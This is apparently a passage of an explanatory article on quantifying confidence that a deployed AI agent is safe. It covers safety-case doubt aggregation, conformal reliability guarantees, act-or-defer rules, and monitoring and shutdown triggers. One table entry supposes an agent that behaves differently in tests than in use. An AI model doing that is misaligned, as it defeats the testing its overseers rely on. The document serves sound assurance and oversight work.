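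They also discuss a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. They treat everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input, and argue that exactly the same inputs would have to occur again. This is stricter than the statistics require, since future inputs only need to come from the same distribution as past ones. Small differences in the distribution are also manageable if the assessor can put an upper bound on how common the new inputs are, as in the earlier calculation for requests in an untested language. Still, few clients could show even that much for an operating system in a new product.

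Developers of the most advanced AI models have no comparable standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) observes that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much safety work a given level of risk calls for, while AI developers have to decide this for themselves. According to Tsipursky, a consultant, work on AI evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar tasks. Milletarì and Kundu draw the same distinction, but it does not set a level at which a system is good enough.

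### How doubts add up in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The bound on p is one piece of that evidence. The rest of the argument has to show that the oracle judged the test results correctly, that the tests resembled real use, and that the deployed agent is the same one that was tested.

Barrett and colleagues studied how doubts about such claims combine, using a method by Bloomfield and Rushby called Assurance 2.0. It offers two formulas for a conclusion that needs every one of n claims to be true, where c is the confidence in a claim:

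product: c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

sum of doubts: at least 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

In their example, a developer promises to detect any new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. To keep the promise, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five more, and they must shut the model down within another day. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in these steps, and some doubt about the reasoning that connects them, multiplying the confidences gives about 20%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the second formula gives no guarantee.

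To be 95% confident in the promise, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. Barrett and colleagues consider this extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case. They state that both formulas assume independent claims, but only the product needs that assumption. The sum of doubts does not, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false. The product is too low if the claims tend to be true or false together, perhaps because one team is responsible for all of them.

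For the agent in the running example, the assessor might hold these doubts after the 1,000 clean tests:

| Reason why p in use might exceed 0.2% | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The agent passed by luck | 1.6% |
| The oracle missed dangerous failures | 2% |
| The tests did not resemble real use | 5% |
| The version in use is different | 1% |
| The agent behaves differently in tests | 3% |

The first figure is the CBI result for a starting belief of 90%, and the others are invented. The doubts add up to 12.6%, so the assessor can be at least 87.4% confident that p is below 0.2%. More tests of the same kind would reduce only the first doubt and leave the other 11% unchanged. The assessor cannot enter a 95% confidence bound in the table as a 5% doubt, because the 95% refers to repeated test campaigns, not to this agent. The assessor also has to use the doubts held after the tests, since a clean record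 makes some problems, such as a faulty oracle, more likely.

An owner who decides by the mean also needs to know how high p would be if each doubt were justified. A 5% chance that the tests are unrepresentative would add 0.05 percentage points to the mean if p were then 1%. A 3% chance that the agent behaves differently in tests would add 3 points, 15 times the break-even value, if the agent would then fail on every real task. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 calls for an explicit assessment of the risk from remaining doubts but does not appear to provide a method for it.

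Both formulas penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by adjusting the results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues criticise such adjustments as subjective. A separate argument for the same conclusion could raise confidence if it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

The individual doubts are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds, with language models in place of the experts. Others can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning. But models with similar training may share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Outside critics can find doubts that insiders have missed. In a case Barrett and colleagues cite, external reviewers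 of a missile-defence system discovered that it could launch by accident.

### Conformal guarantees

The owner can trust the agent with some tasks and not others. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains a correct answer in a stated share of cases. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies this method to systems whose internal workings the user cannot see.

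The method samples several answers to each question from the system, for example ten, and ranks them by how often they occur. A person then checks the answers to a random sample of, say, 99 calibration questions. Suppose the most frequent answer is correct for 90 of them, the second most frequent is correct for another 6, and no correct answer appears for the last 3. For 95% coverage, the method sorts the questions by the rank of the correct answer, with those 3 last, and takes the 95th rank, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. That rank is 2, so the user sees the top two answers to each new question.

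Mouzouni also defines a "reliability level" for users who want only the top answer. It is the number of calibration questions on which that answer was correct, divided by n + 1, which gives 90/100, or 90%, in the example. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The coverage guarantee holds however good or bad the system is, provided that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. However, it holds only on average. A system can have 95% coverage and still be wrong on every unusual question, if unusual questions make up 5% of the total and it is right on all the others. Mouzouni found coverage above 93% on the questions that each model could solve, and attributed shortfalls to questions for which the right answer never appeared, which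 users cannot identify in advance.

The reliability level is closer to a mean than to a confidence bound. Mouzouni presents it as a lower bound on the share of new questions whose top answer is correct, within 1/(n + 1) of the true value. That holds on average over many calibration samples, but the level from a single sample can be too high. If 50 calibration questions all have correct top answers, the level is 50/51, or 98.0%, while the exact 95% lower bound is 94.2%. For the agent's 1,000 clean tests, the level would be 99.9%, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1%. This is again the uniform-prior mean, while the upper bound is 0.3%.

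The level also describes a vote among repeated answers. An agent that issues refunds would have to draw up ten plans, compare them and carry out only the most common one, because it cannot issue ten refunds and then choose among them. The testers would have to test the agent in that form.

### Rules for acting or deferring

The owner can also limit trust by letting the agent act on some tasks and passing the others to a person. Suppose a person's check costs half a unit and prevents every dangerous failure. Passing a task on then earns 0.5 units, and letting the agent act earns 1 − 501q, where q is its failure probability on that task. The agent should act only if q is below about 0.1%. This is half the earlier limit, because the owner now has a better alternative than leaving the task undone.

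The hard part is estimating q for a single task. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions that three language models debate for up to four rounds. After each round, the method records how strongly the models favour the leading answer and how far it is ahead of the next. It then finds the most similar past debates and calculates the share in which the leading answer was right. It lowers that share by one allowance for the differences between the debates and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it continues the debate or defers to a person.

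The user sets a limit on the chance that the system acts on a question and is wrong. The method divides this limit into three parts: the chance that the calibration data are misleading, the remaining chance of error when the system acts, and an allowance for information lost in summarising the debate. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the behaviour of similar debates, and the chance that those assumptions are false adds to the risk.

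Wang and colleagues report that wrong actions used 9–12% of the budget on the benchmarks where the system acted. They had used training data to set each budget so that wrong actions would use at most 10% of it, which largely explains the low usage. The system handled up to 84% of questions alone and was right on up to 96% of those. Simpler confidence thresholds, tuned separately for each task, reached similar accuracy. The new rule's main advantage is that its threshold is fixed before use and its assumptions are stated.

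The budget covers all questions together, so it gives a weaker guarantee about individual actions when the system seldom acts. Suppose its three parts are 3%, 10% and 2%. The error rate among the system's actions is then limited to about 16% if it acts on 77% of questions, but to 42% if it acts on only 10%.

The method is also unsuitable for rare dangerous failures in its present form. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the allowance for chance is at least 7.6 percentage points, so the rule can never show that an answer has less than a 7.6% chance of being wrong, even if the answers in all 512 of the most similar debates were right. Bringing this down to 0.2% would take about 750,000 similar debates without an error. The exact binomial bound would need about 3,000, which is still a lot for a single kind of task.

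### When to reassess the agent

A decision to use the agent is valid only while the conditions it was based on still hold. For risks that a calculation leaves out, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty suggests a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The agent's owner can choose in advance which events will lead them to reconsider the decision.

A change in the stakes is one such event. If the agent is allowed to make larger payments and a dangerous failure now costs 1,000 units, the break-even value of p falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. The owner then needs about 3,000 clean tests for 95% confidence instead of 1,500, even though the agent hasn't changed.

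A change in the mix of tasks has a similar effect. With 1,500 clean tests, the bound equals the limit, and any increase in the share of a risky kind of task could push p above it. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, and it stays within the limit as long as no kind of task becomes more than twice as common as in the tests. The owner can check each kind's share every week and reassess when one has doubled.

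Changes to the model, its instructions, its tools or the services around it also call for a new assessment. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was sure it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. The agent's owner could find out which outside services to monitor by switching them off one at a time in a test copy.

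After a dangerous failure, the owner should suspend the agent and look for the cause, even though the mean failure probability alone might not justify it. Under a uniform prior, one failure in use after 1,000 clean tests still leaves that mean just below 0.2%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* reports a result by Littlewood and Wright that, once the developer repairs the fault, it is more conservative to keep the old record, count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start testing again. Suppose a system needs 4,602 clean tests under the uniform prior and fails on test 4,000. Starting again would take 4,602 further tests, while keeping the record would take 5,229.

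Minor mistakes can give an earlier warning. If the agent made them on 2% of its test tasks, the owner should expect about 20 in a day of 1,000 tasks. A day with 35 or more would occur by chance only about once in two years, so 35 could serve as an alarm threshold. But the 2% is an estimate from 1,000 tests. If the true rate was 2.5% all along, the alarm would go off about once a month, so the owner should adjust the threshold as more data arrive.

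The speed of the response matters as much as the choice of events. Under the seven-day limit that Barrett and colleagues examined, an agent with 1,000 tasks a day could handle 7,000 more before anyone stopped it. If an update had raised its p to 1%, about 70 of those tasks would end in a dangerous failure. An automatic cut-off at the first dangerous failure would stop the same agent after about 100 tasks on average, if the monitor recognises the failure at once.
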